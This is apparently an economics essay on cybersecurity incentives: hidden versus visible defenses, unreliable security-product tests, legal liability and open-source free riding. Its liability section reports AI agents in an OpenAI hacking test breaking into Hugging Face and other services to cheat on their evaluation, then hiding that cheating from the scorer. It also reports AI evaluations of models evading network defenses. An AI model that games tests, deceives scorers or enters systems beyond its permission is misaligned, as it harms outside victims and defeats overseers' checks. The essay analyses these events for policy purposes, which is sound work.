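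The attacker may also move to the next firm. Kunreuther and Heal compare this with a burglar alarm. A sign announcing the alarm sends burglars to the neighbors, but a hidden alarm makes every house in the street riskier to rob. They cite Ayres and Levitt's study of LoJack, a concealed device for recovering stolen cars. In high-crime areas, an additional LoJack brought society benefits of up to 15 times its cost, of which the car's owner received less than 10 percent.

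An attacker who scans the internet can often see that a server requires a login or runs patched software, but can't see the monitoring software inside the network. Firms therefore have a private reason to favor visible defenses that send attackers elsewhere, and too little reason to buy hidden ones that help catch them. Total security spending could look adequate even if too little of it went to these hidden defenses.

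In *Network Security and Contagion*, Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013) worked out when total security spending becomes too large. They found that one firm's neglect can push others into overspending even if attacks fall at random, and they illustrate this with a hub linked to four other members of a network.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a supplier serves four customers. An attack starts at one of the five firms at random and spreads through any unprotected firm. Each infected firm loses $1 million, and a perfect defense costs $300,000. If all four customers protect themselves, the supplier's expected loss is only $200,000, so it does not buy the defense. While the supplier is exposed, each customer would face an expected loss of $400,000 without the defense, so all four keep buying it. Defenses and expected losses total $1.4 million. The total would be $1.1 million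 if only the supplier bought the defense, even though more firms would suffer break-ins on average. The supplier's decision not to buy therefore leads its customers to spend too much on defense.

In the 2016 version of their paper, Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar then consider an attacker who sees every firm's defenses and starts the attack where it will do the most damage. Each firm's spending now pushes the attack toward other firms, which respond by spending more. In the 2013 version, they call this an "arms race" and give conditions for it in networks where all firms are in similar positions. If the attacker can switch targets easily, firms spend more than is best for them as a group. If switching is hard enough, the attacker behaves almost as if choosing at random, and firms spend too little.

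An AI agent that can check thousands of servers in minutes can easily find a weaker target, which favors overspending. But in this model, the attacker strikes only one firm at first. An attacker that can hit every profitable target at once doesn't have to choose among them. This favors underspending, because a firm that protects itself diverts few attacks to its neighbors, while an unprotected firm still gives attackers a way into its partners.

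Attackers have not reached that point yet. The agent in the July 2026 campaign probed only a tiny fraction of the installations it had found, and ransomware gangs still need people to negotiate. While these limits last, some firms may well overspend on visible defenses. If agents remove those limits, the case that markets undersupply defenses gets stronger.

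## Why buyers cannot tell good defenses from bad

Even after a firm sets its security budget, it often can't tell which products work. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970, using the example of used cars, that buyers who can't judge quality won't pay extra for it, so sellers of good products may leave the market. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad car.

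A hypothetical firm has a 25 percent chance each year of a break-in that would cost it $500,000. A good monitoring product cuts that chance to 5 percent, so it is worth $100,000 a year to the firm. It costs $70,000 to supply. A bad product looks identical but cuts the chance only to 21 percent, so it is worth $20,000. It costs $10,000 to supply.

A good product might be worth $100,000 to a buyer and cost $70,000 to supply, while a bad one is worth $20,000. If half of the products on sale are bad, a buyer who can't tell them apart will offer at most the average value, $60,000. Sellers of the good product would lose $10,000 on each sale, so they leave the market. Once buyers realize that only bad products remain, they offer no more than $20,000. Each missing sale of a good product wastes $30,000, the difference between its value and its cost. The market therefore undersupplies the good product,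 even if a break-in would harm only the buyer.

The collapse depends on the share of bad products. If buyers believed at least 62.5 percent of products were good, they would offer $70,000 or more, and good sellers could stay in the market. But at $70,000, a bad seller earns $60,000 on each sale and a good seller earns nothing, so newcomers have a strong reason to sell the bad product.

Anderson applied the used-car model to security products in 2001. He added that the people who choose a product are often not the people who suffer when it fails. Managers may knowingly buy a second-rate product from a famous company, because nobody will fire them for it. He had no data on product quality, so his account was plausible but untested.

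### Whether sellers know

In *The Market for Silver Bullets*, the financial cryptographer Ian Grigg (2008) disputed Akerlof's assumption that sellers know more than buyers about the quality of what they sell. The owner of a used car has learned its faults by driving it, but the seller of a security product may know no better than the buyer how it will perform against a real attacker. Grigg's example was that anyone can kick a gate to see whether it holds, but setting off a burglar alarm shows only that it makes a noise. Hiring a burglar to test the alarm would show what one burglar could do, if he told the truth. Grigg concluded that neither side knows enough to make a rational decision, and he called products sold in this way silver bullets.

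Grigg also argued that firms that cannot judge defenses buy what other firms have bought. They do so because bad publicity after a breach can cost a firm more than the breach itself, and its rivals have a reason to point to any defense it lacked. This copying produces a list of "best practices" that protects managers from blame, while a firm that tries something better takes the risk alone.

If sellers do know which products are good, a guarantee can reveal this to buyers. In the example, a promise to pay the full $500,000 after any break-in would cost the good seller $25,000 a year on average and the bad seller $105,000. At any price between $95,000 and $115,000, the good seller would profit and a bad seller who copied the offer would lose money.

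If sellers don't know how well their products work, guaranteeing them is risky, and a law requiring sellers to disclose quality would produce nothing useful. Someone first has to find out how well the products work. Grigg favored better measurement, open sharing of information about attacks, and laws like California's, which requires companies to notify people whose data has been stolen. He distrusted official lists of approved practices because attackers can read them too.

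Sellers could probably learn more than Grigg allowed. A thousand customers like the invented firm would have about 50 break-ins a year with the good product and about 210 with the bad one. No single buyer could see this difference, but a seller could if its customers noticed their break-ins and reported them.

Grigg admitted that his evidence was anecdotal. In Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), he proposed comparing sellers' claims with their customers' incident rates, but doubted that anyone independent would pay for the comparison. The same post quotes research by the analyst firm Forrester, commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA. Nearly all the companies in that research rated their controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. Grigg pointed out that people who buy a bad car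 find out afterwards, whereas buyers of bad security may not.

### What buyers report

The fullest attempt to document the problem is Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020), for which the consultant Joseph Hubback held more than 100 confidential interviews between April and September of that year. About half were with chief information security officers, the executives in charge of a company's security, and the rest were with vendors, business leaders, testing organizations, government agencies and regulators. Ninety percent of interviewees thought security technology was less effective than it needed to be. One security chief said that firms buy it, then "cross our fingers and hope the technology will work."

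None of the interviewees referred to a common definition of effectiveness, and almost all needed a couple of minutes to think about how they judged it. About two-thirds proposed independent, public testing as the remedy.

The study is better evidence of buyers' ignorance than of its cause. After his open questions, Hubback suggested that the root problem was economic, and everyone who saw a problem with the technology agreed. People often agree with an explanation that an interviewer suggests. Garrison Technology, which sells security products, paid for his time, and the interviewees were not a random sample. According to the report, security spending rose by 58 percent over five years while breaches rose by 67 percent, but this could happen even if every product worked, provided that attacks grew faster.

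A larger survey, conducted by the research firm Vanson Bourne for the security company Sophos, had similar results. It covered 5,000 IT and security decision-makers in 17 countries. *The Cybersecurity Trust Reality in 2026* (Munshaw 2026) reports that only 5 percent said they and their organization fully trusted their security vendors. Seventy-nine percent found it hard to assess new vendors, 47 percent said vendors' information was not factual or detailed enough, and 43 percent said they lacked the skills to judge. Small businesses reported lacking these skills more often than large ones.

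Sophos was marketing itself as trustworthy, and asking whether buyers trust a company is different from asking whether its product works. Still, 62 percent of respondents also found it hard to assess the vendors they already used. That fits Grigg's account better than Akerlof's, in which a car's owner learns its quality by driving it.

### The rise and decline of MITRE's tests

The independent testing that Hubback's interviewees wanted already existed. MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs security programs for the US government, has kept a public catalog of attackers' techniques called ATT&CK since 2015. In 2019 it began testing commercial products against those techniques. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) that earlier tests by others had used inconsistent methods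 and scoring.

Each year, MITRE recreates the methods of real hacking groups from published reports and runs the attacks on a test network monitored by a vendor's product. The products are mostly endpoint detection and response tools, which look for signs of an intruder on a company's computers. Vendors volunteer, and they know in advance which group MITRE will imitate. In 2024 they also had a day to change their products' settings and try again. MITRE publishes the results but doesn't rank the vendors.

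The figures in Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) show how the tests changed:

| Year | Vendors taking part | Share of attack steps detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | 75% on average |
| 2023 | 29 | 73% on average |
| 2024 | 19 | Below 50% for two-thirds of vendors |
| 2025 | 11 | Almost 100% on average |

MITRE's test results from different years are not directly comparable, because MITRE imitates different attackers each time. But a test gives buyers little help in choosing between participants if most of them score almost 100 percent.

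Vendors used the early results as advertising. In 2022 SentinelOne reported detecting 108 of 109 steps. In 2023 Palo Alto Networks claimed to be the only vendor with a perfect score, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100 percent, using a looser count that included steps their products had recorded without raising an alert.

A product can detect every attack by flagging everything as suspicious. In 2024 MITRE therefore mixed harmless activity into its test and counted each product's alerts. Some vendors responded with settings that raised alerts on the harmless activity too, which would overwhelm a real security team. Forrester found that one vendor had raised more than a million alerts across three scenarios. The number of alerts that products marked as serious ranged from under 10 to over 5,000.

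According to Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (2024), a vendor that claims 100 percent is probably showing selected results, using settings that no customer could tolerate, or treating a learning exercise as a contest. The special settings are partial evidence against Grigg's argument, since a vendor that chooses them knows something about its product that its customers don't. But the vendor may still not know how many real break-ins the product prevents.

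Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would skip that year's MITRE test, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on the same day in September. All three said they wanted their engineers to work on their own products. Clancy agreed that the tests took a lot of vendors' time. He conceded that MITRE may have made them too hard, and that a yearly forum where vendors helped set the objectives had lapsed.

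Others thought the tests had become a publicity exercise. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, called them "vendor theater," although his company, which competes with all three, took part that year. Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced its withdrawal in a post that also mentioned its 100 percent detection in the previous two rounds. A vendor with an old perfect score can keep advertising it, and entering again could lower the score but not raise it.

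MITRE (2025) published the results in December. Its test imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for tricking staff into giving it access, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group, and included attacks on cloud services for the first time. Sophos (2025) advertised "100% detection coverage," a figure that does not account for alert volume or false alarms. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that Sophos's product generated hundreds of alerts where CrowdStrike's generated a handful, though many of Sophos's alerts were low or medium severity. Sophos's product was also one of three that blocked harmless activity in a test for false alarms.

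MITRE dropped one of its seven protection tests because it was too hard to tell an attacker's changes to login systems from an administrator's legitimate work. Defenders have the same difficulty. In the ransomware attack that Unit 42 described in September 2026, the AI agents used a stolen administrator account.

A test fixes a market for lemons only if good and bad products get different results. If both kinds pass, buyers in the example still offer $60,000. The withdrawals made the results even harder to use, because buyers could not tell whether a vendor had withdrawn to hide a weakness or because it had other priorities.

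MITRE has tried to win vendors back. It set up an advisory council in February 2026 and advertised that year's round as having a unified scoring framework and "no vendor-controlled results" (MITRE, 2026). *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) describes a rival, a six-month program called PIVOT run by the British company SE Labs. Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Sophos and Broadcom have joined. SE Labs follows each attack from start to finish and separates products that only detect an intruder from those that stop one before serious harm. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester will check the evidence before publication in January 2027. The vendors' move to PIVOT suggests that they still value independent tests, at least when the terms suit them.

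### Why AI attackers make judging harder

Replaying a known attack against a defense shows only whether the defense recognizes that attack, and an AI agent can try several others in an afternoon. Grigg described a slower version of this problem with human attackers. American bank regulators began to insist on two-factor login in late 2004, and within a year, before the banks had agreed on how to comply, criminals were getting around it with malicious software in customers' browsers.

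One answer is to test defenses with AI agents as the attackers, but so far such tests have mostly measured the attackers, and their results quickly become outdated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attack simulated company networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that these networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alerts. AISI therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI also found that the model's results kept improving up to the computing limit it had set, so a network that survives a test may fall to an attacker who uses more computing power.

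In September 2026 the security company Irregular published *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation of a new OpenAI model. The model succeeded every time at simulated network attacks but evaded defenses only 52 percent of the time, about the same as an earlier model, and it did not break into any fully hardened target. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs 2026) reports that by early December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz 2026) adds that AISI had hardened this network and had not planted a route for the attacker to find.

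Irregular and AISI used different tests, so their results don't show how much the models improved in between. But a buyer who concluded in September that hardened systems were safe from AI attackers would have had to reconsider within three months. SE Labs' schedule has the same weakness, because the company planned to attack products from July to October and its results will be three to six months old when buyers first read them.

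A firm also cannot learn much from its own experience. Suppose the invented firm buys a product that is equally likely to be good or bad, then goes three years without a break-in. This would happen 86 percent of the time with a good product and 49 percent of the time with a bad one, so the firm should raise its estimate that the product is good from 50 percent to only about 63 percent. Ten years without a break-in would raise the estimate to 86 percent, but by then attackers and the product would both have changed.

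The calculation also assumes that the firm would notice a break-in. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes authorized test attacks in which government testers took control of the core of two organizations' networks. One organization detected and contained the initial intrusion, but the other noticed nothing. Without the test, the second organization's managers could have concluded that their defenses were working.

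### What product tests leave out

Some testers have begun to use AI in tests of defensive products. In AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026), 11 of 14 business products passed. According to an automatically generated summary, DoNews' *AV-Comparatives 2026企业防护测试揭晓* (2026), the test used 50 attack scenarios, some of them built with AI help, and the top grade required 92 percent or better. The scenarios covered whole attacks, from the first fraudulent email to the theft of data. But a scenario written with AI help is a weaker test than an agent that reacts to the defense during the attack. The 8 percent of attacks that a top product may miss also matter more if an attacker can easily try again. An attacker with an independent 8 percent chance on each attempt would get in at least once in 20 attempts about 81 percent of the time.

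Vendors of newer AI defense tools also publish their own tests. In March 2026, VectorCertain announced that its SecureAgent product had blocked every attack in the company's own evaluation, which was modeled on MITRE's method. The company made clear that these were not MITRE's results. It also reported no false alarms, based on 13 legitimate actions. A product that wrongly blocked one harmless action in five would still pass such a test about 5 percent of the time, yet it would cause frequent false alarms in use, because a company's computers perform harmless actions all day.

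All of these tests measure how a product responds to particular attacks. A buyer needs to know how many fewer break-ins to expect from buying it, which also depends on how often attackers come, how well the staff set the product up, and whether anyone reads its alerts at night. A firm using the Gordon-Loeb model therefore cannot substitute a 100 percent detection score for a value of the parameter a.

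### How far reputation, trials and expert buyers help

Akerlof had an explanation for why used cars sell despite his argument. According to Grigg, he predicted that guarantees, brand names, chains, licensing and certification would develop to meet buyers' and sellers' needs. Security has many of these too. A large vendor has a reputation to protect, and 45 percent of the buyers in the Sophos survey said a lack of trust made them more likely to switch.

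However, reputation works only if customers can trace a failure to the product. After a break-in, a vendor can often blame the customer's settings or staff, and it may be right. The managers Anderson describes, who buy from famous companies to avoid blame, also weaken the link between a vendor's popularity and its quality.

A trial shows how hard a product is to install and how often it raises false alarms. It rarely shows whether the product stops attackers, because a firm with a 25 percent yearly chance of a break-in has only about a 2 percent chance of one during a month's trial.

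A more serious objection to the lemons argument is that large buyers, such as a bank with its own testers, can compare products. If the vendor sells the same product to everyone, small firms benefit from the bank's testing without paying for it. But about half of Hubback's interviewees were security chiefs, many from very large companies and elite government organizations, and he still found almost universal dissatisfaction. Small firms also have different needs. A bank with a night shift may be able to handle thousands of serious alerts, but a firm with no security staff would ignore them all.

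The information problem is also smaller for simple defenses. A firm can check a login requirement by trying to open the page without logging in, and it can look up whether it has installed a patch. These were also the defenses that stopped the agent in the July 2026 campaign. The lemons problem is probably worst for products that claim to catch intruders the simple defenses have missed.

Buyers can also test defenses by attacking their own networks. Picus sells simulated attacks that customers run against their own defenses. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) summarizes its latest results, which show defenses improving but continued gaps in detecting intruders and preventing ransomware. AI agents could make such tests much cheaper and more realistic. Grigg was skeptical partly because it was hard to hire a competent, representative and honest burglar.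 A firm that ran a capable agent against its own network every month, with and without a product switched on, could see much of the difference the product makes. But it would need staff who could run the test safely and act on the results, and the smallest firms have no such staff.

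## Who pays when an AI agent breaks in

A firm that suffers a break-in could try to recover its loss from the attacker, from the company that sold it faulty software or, if an AI agent carried out the attack, from the agent's developer. A party that never pays has little financial reason to prevent the next break-in. In the United States, the victim usually bears most of the loss, and the hypothetical firm that lost $2 million would have trouble collecting from anyone.

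### The attacker

The police rarely catch attackers. The think tank Third Way estimated in 2018 that only about three in 1,000 cyber incidents reported to the FBI led to an arrest. At that rate, a firm that lost $2 million could expect to recover only about $6,000, even if every arrested attacker repaid his victims in full. Some attackers remain out of reach even after investigators identify them. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, but Russia does not extradite its citizens.

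Investigators sometimes recover money. In 2021 the US Justice Department seized about $2.3 million of the ransom that the fuel company Colonial Pipeline had paid. That covered roughly half the ransom and none of the cost of the shutdown.

### The software vendor

If the attacker got in through a flaw in commercial software, the firm might blame the vendor. But software licenses typically disclaim most promises about quality and limit the vendor's liability to roughly what the customer paid. American courts usually enforce such terms between businesses. A fault in bidding software led the construction company M.A. Mortenson to bid $1.95 million too low, and the vendor had already sent a corrected version to some other customers. Washington's Supreme Court still upheld the license in 2000, which limited Mortenson's claim to the fee it had paid.

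The largest recent test of these liability limits came from a faulty software update rather than an attack. On July 19, 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which insures companies against such outages, estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract with Delta capped its liability in the single-digit millions, less than 2 percent of Delta's claimed losses. They also blamed Delta for its slow recovery, since other airlines had resumed normal service sooner.

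Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court, arguing that a liability cap cannot protect a vendor that was grossly negligent, meaning extremely careless. It claims that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. In May 2025 the judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. Such a cap therefore leaves a vendor some reason to avoid extreme carelessness but little reason to take more care than that.

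Vendors have a reasonable argument for caps on their liability. One flaw can harm thousands of customers at once, and a vendor that promised to cover all their losses would have to charge much more or risk bankruptcy. Large customers can also offer to pay extra for a higher cap, but small customers rarely can, and buyers who can't judge a product's quality don't know how much protection they are giving up. Caps also rule out the full guarantees that would help a good seller stand out. Atlantic Council's *Design questions in the software liability debate* (2024) traces decades of proposals to make vendors of insecure software pay. These proposals regained attention when the US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy took up the idea.

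### People with no contract

Outsiders who have no contract with the firm or its vendor can sue for negligence, but under the economic loss rule, many American courts reject negligence claims from people who have lost only money. If a careless driver damages a bridge, the driver must pay the bridge's owner for the repair but owes nothing to the shops that lost customers while it was closed. Judges worry that without the rule, one mistake could make someone liable to an unlimited number of people.

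The rule has blocked claims over stolen data. After hackers took millions of card numbers from the retailer TJX, banks sued it over the resulting fraud and the cost of replacing cards. In 2009 a federal appeals court rejected their negligence claim but let some other claims continue. States differ, and in 2018 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court allowed employees of the hospital group UPMC to sue for negligence over the theft of their personal data.

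Suppose the invented firm pays $70,000 a year for software under a contract that limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. Even if the firm proves that the vendor was at fault, it can expect at most about $76,000 from the vendor and the attacker together. The firm bears more than 96 percent of the loss unless it has insurance that covers the break-in.

Making the breached firm bear the loss can be reasonable. If the attacker got in through a page the firm left open without a login, the firm could have prevented the break-in most cheaply, and paying for it gives the firm a reason to be careful. But if the attacker used a flaw that thousands of firms share, the vendor could have fixed it once for all of them.

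### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Unlike most victims, Hugging Face eventually learned who was responsible for its break-in of July 2026, and the responsible company had money to pay.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had made them less likely to refuse such work. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents broke into Hugging Face to get information that would help them cheat on the test.

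Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the public models. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside investigators and strengthened its monitoring. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts, which left some of the work to people who had no part in the test. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also entered four accounts on four other services during the incident.

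Hugging Face discovered the attack itself, with the help of AI that sorts through security alerts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gave most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8 | The main part of the attack begins |
| July 11–13 | The attack reaches its peak |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
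| July 17 | OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the attack affected its data |
| July 19 | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| August 26 | OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish detailed findings |

OpenAI's first announcement credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity. That is hard to reconcile with the later timeline, which puts OpenAI's alert three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

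Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it a crime. He also said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, saw no sign by the end of July that OpenAI would face a criminal investigation.

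OpenAI helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions on security work. Delangue also wanted a full record of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power. As of July 27, OpenAI had agreed to neither, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). Four days later, Delangue said the two companies were having "good conversations." He wanted the computing power to help Hugging Face's users build defenses, so it would be closer to a contribution to a public good than to compensation.

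Delangue said on CNN that he didn't want to sue. He preferred collaboration, and said his company of about 200 people had neither the legal resources nor the will to spend its time on a lawsuit. That may well have been sensible for Hugging Face, especially since OpenAI was both a customer and a partner. But a ruling would have clarified the law for every later victim and AI developer. Hugging Face would have paid for the ruling and received only a small part of the benefit. Court precedents can therefore be undersupplied for the same reason as patches to free software.

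Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on September 29, alleging that it had violated the state's computer-access law. The group is not asking for damages. It wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

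### Which laws might reach the developer

Hugging Face would have had several possible claims, each with a weak point. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes four kinds of liability that could apply to AI developers.

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks one could plausibly argue that OpenAI should have isolated its test better and monitored it more closely. But LawAI describes a general duty to prevent physical injuries, and nobody at Hugging Face was hurt. OpenAI could invoke the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses, and Hugging Face could answer that the attack damaged its machines.

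Product liability makes sellers pay for injuries caused by defective products, even if they were careful. It fits poorly with a research prototype that nobody has sold. A court might instead treat hacking tests as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite, for which the person in charge must pay however careful they were. Or it might treat an agent like an employee, whose employer is liable for harm done on the job. LawAI considers extending employer liability to agents plausible, but it would be new law.

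The federal hacking law lets victims sue, but it targets people who break in intentionally and expressly rules out suits over negligently designed software. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that such laws could be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for humans. Chesterman (2026) similarly argues in *They can book trips and manage work projects* that the law can handle many of the mistakes agents make, but that the questions get harder when people lose control of the agents.

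### Why nobody had to report it

Victims can sue only if they know whose agent attacked them. Hugging Face analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events and still couldn't tell which model was behind them. It found out because OpenAI came forward, though OpenAI probably had no legal duty to do so.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only "critical safety incidents." These cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or involve deception that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and, as far as anyone has shown, cost far less than $1 billion.

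The deception clause comes closer to applying. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents tried to hide their cheating, but they were mostly trying to fool the test's automatic scorer. A regulator would have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could dispute that.

A reporting threshold for each incident also misses harm that adds up across incidents. A hundred break-ins that cost $5 million each would do $500 million of damage, and a developer might not have to report any of them. A small break-in can also be an early warning. OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site and the coding platform RubyGems in May, and OpenAI did not disclose either incident until outside researchers found it.

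The high thresholds were partly a political choice. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required broader reporting and annual audits, and a narrower law followed. States have therefore turned to consumer protection laws. *Media Monitor* lists Alabama, Montana, a coalition of 15 other states, and California among those using them to demand information from OpenAI. Lawmakers wrote these laws to catch companies that cheat their customers, which is not what Hugging Face is complaining about.

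### Proposals in Washington and Brussels

The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but experts doubt that American law covers rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Relying on lawsuits also requires victims who are willing to sue, and the best-known victim was unwilling. At the White House on September 29, AI executives signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding."

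On the same day, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking can apply to both (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). By October 1, he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the legislation (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

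Senators have discussed two other approaches:

- A bill by Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote.
- Another group has debated a "duty of care," under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

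None of these proposals had become law by early December. Any bill Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In Europe, the pressure comes from regulators. Euronews reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly this month. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers internal tests. A fine would give developers a reason to prevent break-ins but would not repay the victims. The EU's new product liability rules compensate only individuals, not companies like Hugging Face.

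### The dispute over liability

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks AI companies should do more of this work themselves. In *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*, Martin (2026) challenges them to set out a realistic framework for legal accountability for what agents do. He argues that criminals had so far done little damage with AI, and that it would be "insane" if people had more to fear from law-abiding companies' models than from criminals. He wrote this in September, before American and Swiss officials reported their recent cases, but his point about the companies' own agents doesn't depend on what criminals do.

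The argument for liability assumes that developers could prevent much of the harm at a reasonable cost but would not do so otherwise. The Hugging Face case gives this some support. After the attack, OpenAI tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity," which suggests that better precautions were available and that speed was one reason to do without them. But no court ordered these changes, so reputation and the fear of regulation already have some effect.

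Supporters also disagree about how strict the rule should be. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the main dispute as whether developers should pay for all harm their agents cause (strict liability) or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented (negligence). Hawley's recklessness standard is easier on developers than either, while Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

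In a hypothetical example, a developer's hacking tests cause outsiders $10 million of expected harm a year, and better containment would cost $3 million and reduce the harm to $2 million. A developer that never pays for the harm has no financial reason to buy the containment. Under negligence, it would buy the containment, because a court would probably find it unreasonable to skip a $3 million precaution that prevents $8 million of harm. Under strict liability, it would also buy the containment, but it would have to pay for the remaining $2 million of harm too, for a total of $5 million instead of $3 million.

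Suppose the tests cost $5 million in total and are worth $4 million to the developer and another $3 million to defenders elsewhere who learn from the results. The tests are worth running, and under negligence the developer runs them. Under strict liability it cancels them, because it would bear the full cost and lose $1 million. If outsiders learned nothing, canceling the tests would be the right decision. The objection that liability harms research is therefore strongest for tests whose results developers share, and weak for tests that mainly help a company build its next product.

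Open models are a harder case because a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't monitor its users or withdraw it later. Critics of California's vetoed bill, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, argued that holding developers responsible for what others did with their models would discourage open release. Fewer open releases could also hurt defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack data, so it used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. The critics' objection depends on liability reaching developers who had no practical way to prevent the misuse. That seems likely under strict liability for every misuse, but less so under Hawley's plan, which holds developers liable for reckless design.

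Security testers, who break into systems with permission, have a similar worry that a badly written law could make them or their toolmakers liable for ordinary work. A law could protect tests on systems whose owners have agreed to them and still make the tester pay if an agent attacks anyone else. The Hugging Face break-in began as a security test, so a blanket exemption for testing would exempt the kind of case that prompted these proposals.

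Several Republican senators also fear falling behind China. This is a good reason to reject liability only if the extra caution would slow American developers enough to matter and the lost lead would be worth more than the harm prevented. Liability in American courts would also do little about attackers who use Chinese models, as the operator of the July campaign that Unit 42 studied did.

Liability could also make developers more secretive. OpenAI accepted responsibility within a day of finding the evidence, when doing so carried little legal risk. A developer that expected to pay millions might look less hard for evidence against itself, or say nothing about what it found. Supporters of liability therefore need a reporting duty that applies well below $1 billion, with a penalty for silence that exceeds the cost of admitting the break-in.

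## Who fixes shared software and shares warnings

Liability can make a company pay for flaws in software it sells. But much of the code inside commercial products is open source, meaning that anyone may read, copy and change it for free, and its authors promise nothing. One example is curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, says more than 30 billion devices run it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, explains in *ignore the slop* (2026) that no law forces an open-source project to fix its flaws.

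### Why users wait for each other

A fix for curl and a warning about an attacker are public goods, so each user can hope that somebody else will pay for them.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), Hal Varian models a group whose safety depends on its members' total effort. The member that gains most relative to its costs does all the work, and the others free ride, contributing nothing.

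Suppose ten firms use the same free library, and checking it for flaws costs $5,000 a week. The first week of checking is worth $8,000 to the largest firm and $2,000 to each of the other nine. Each additional week is worth half as much as the one before. The largest firm pays for one week and stops, because a second would be worth only $4,000 to it. The others pay nothing. But the second week would be worth $13,000 to the ten firms together and the third $6,500, so three weeks would be best for the group.

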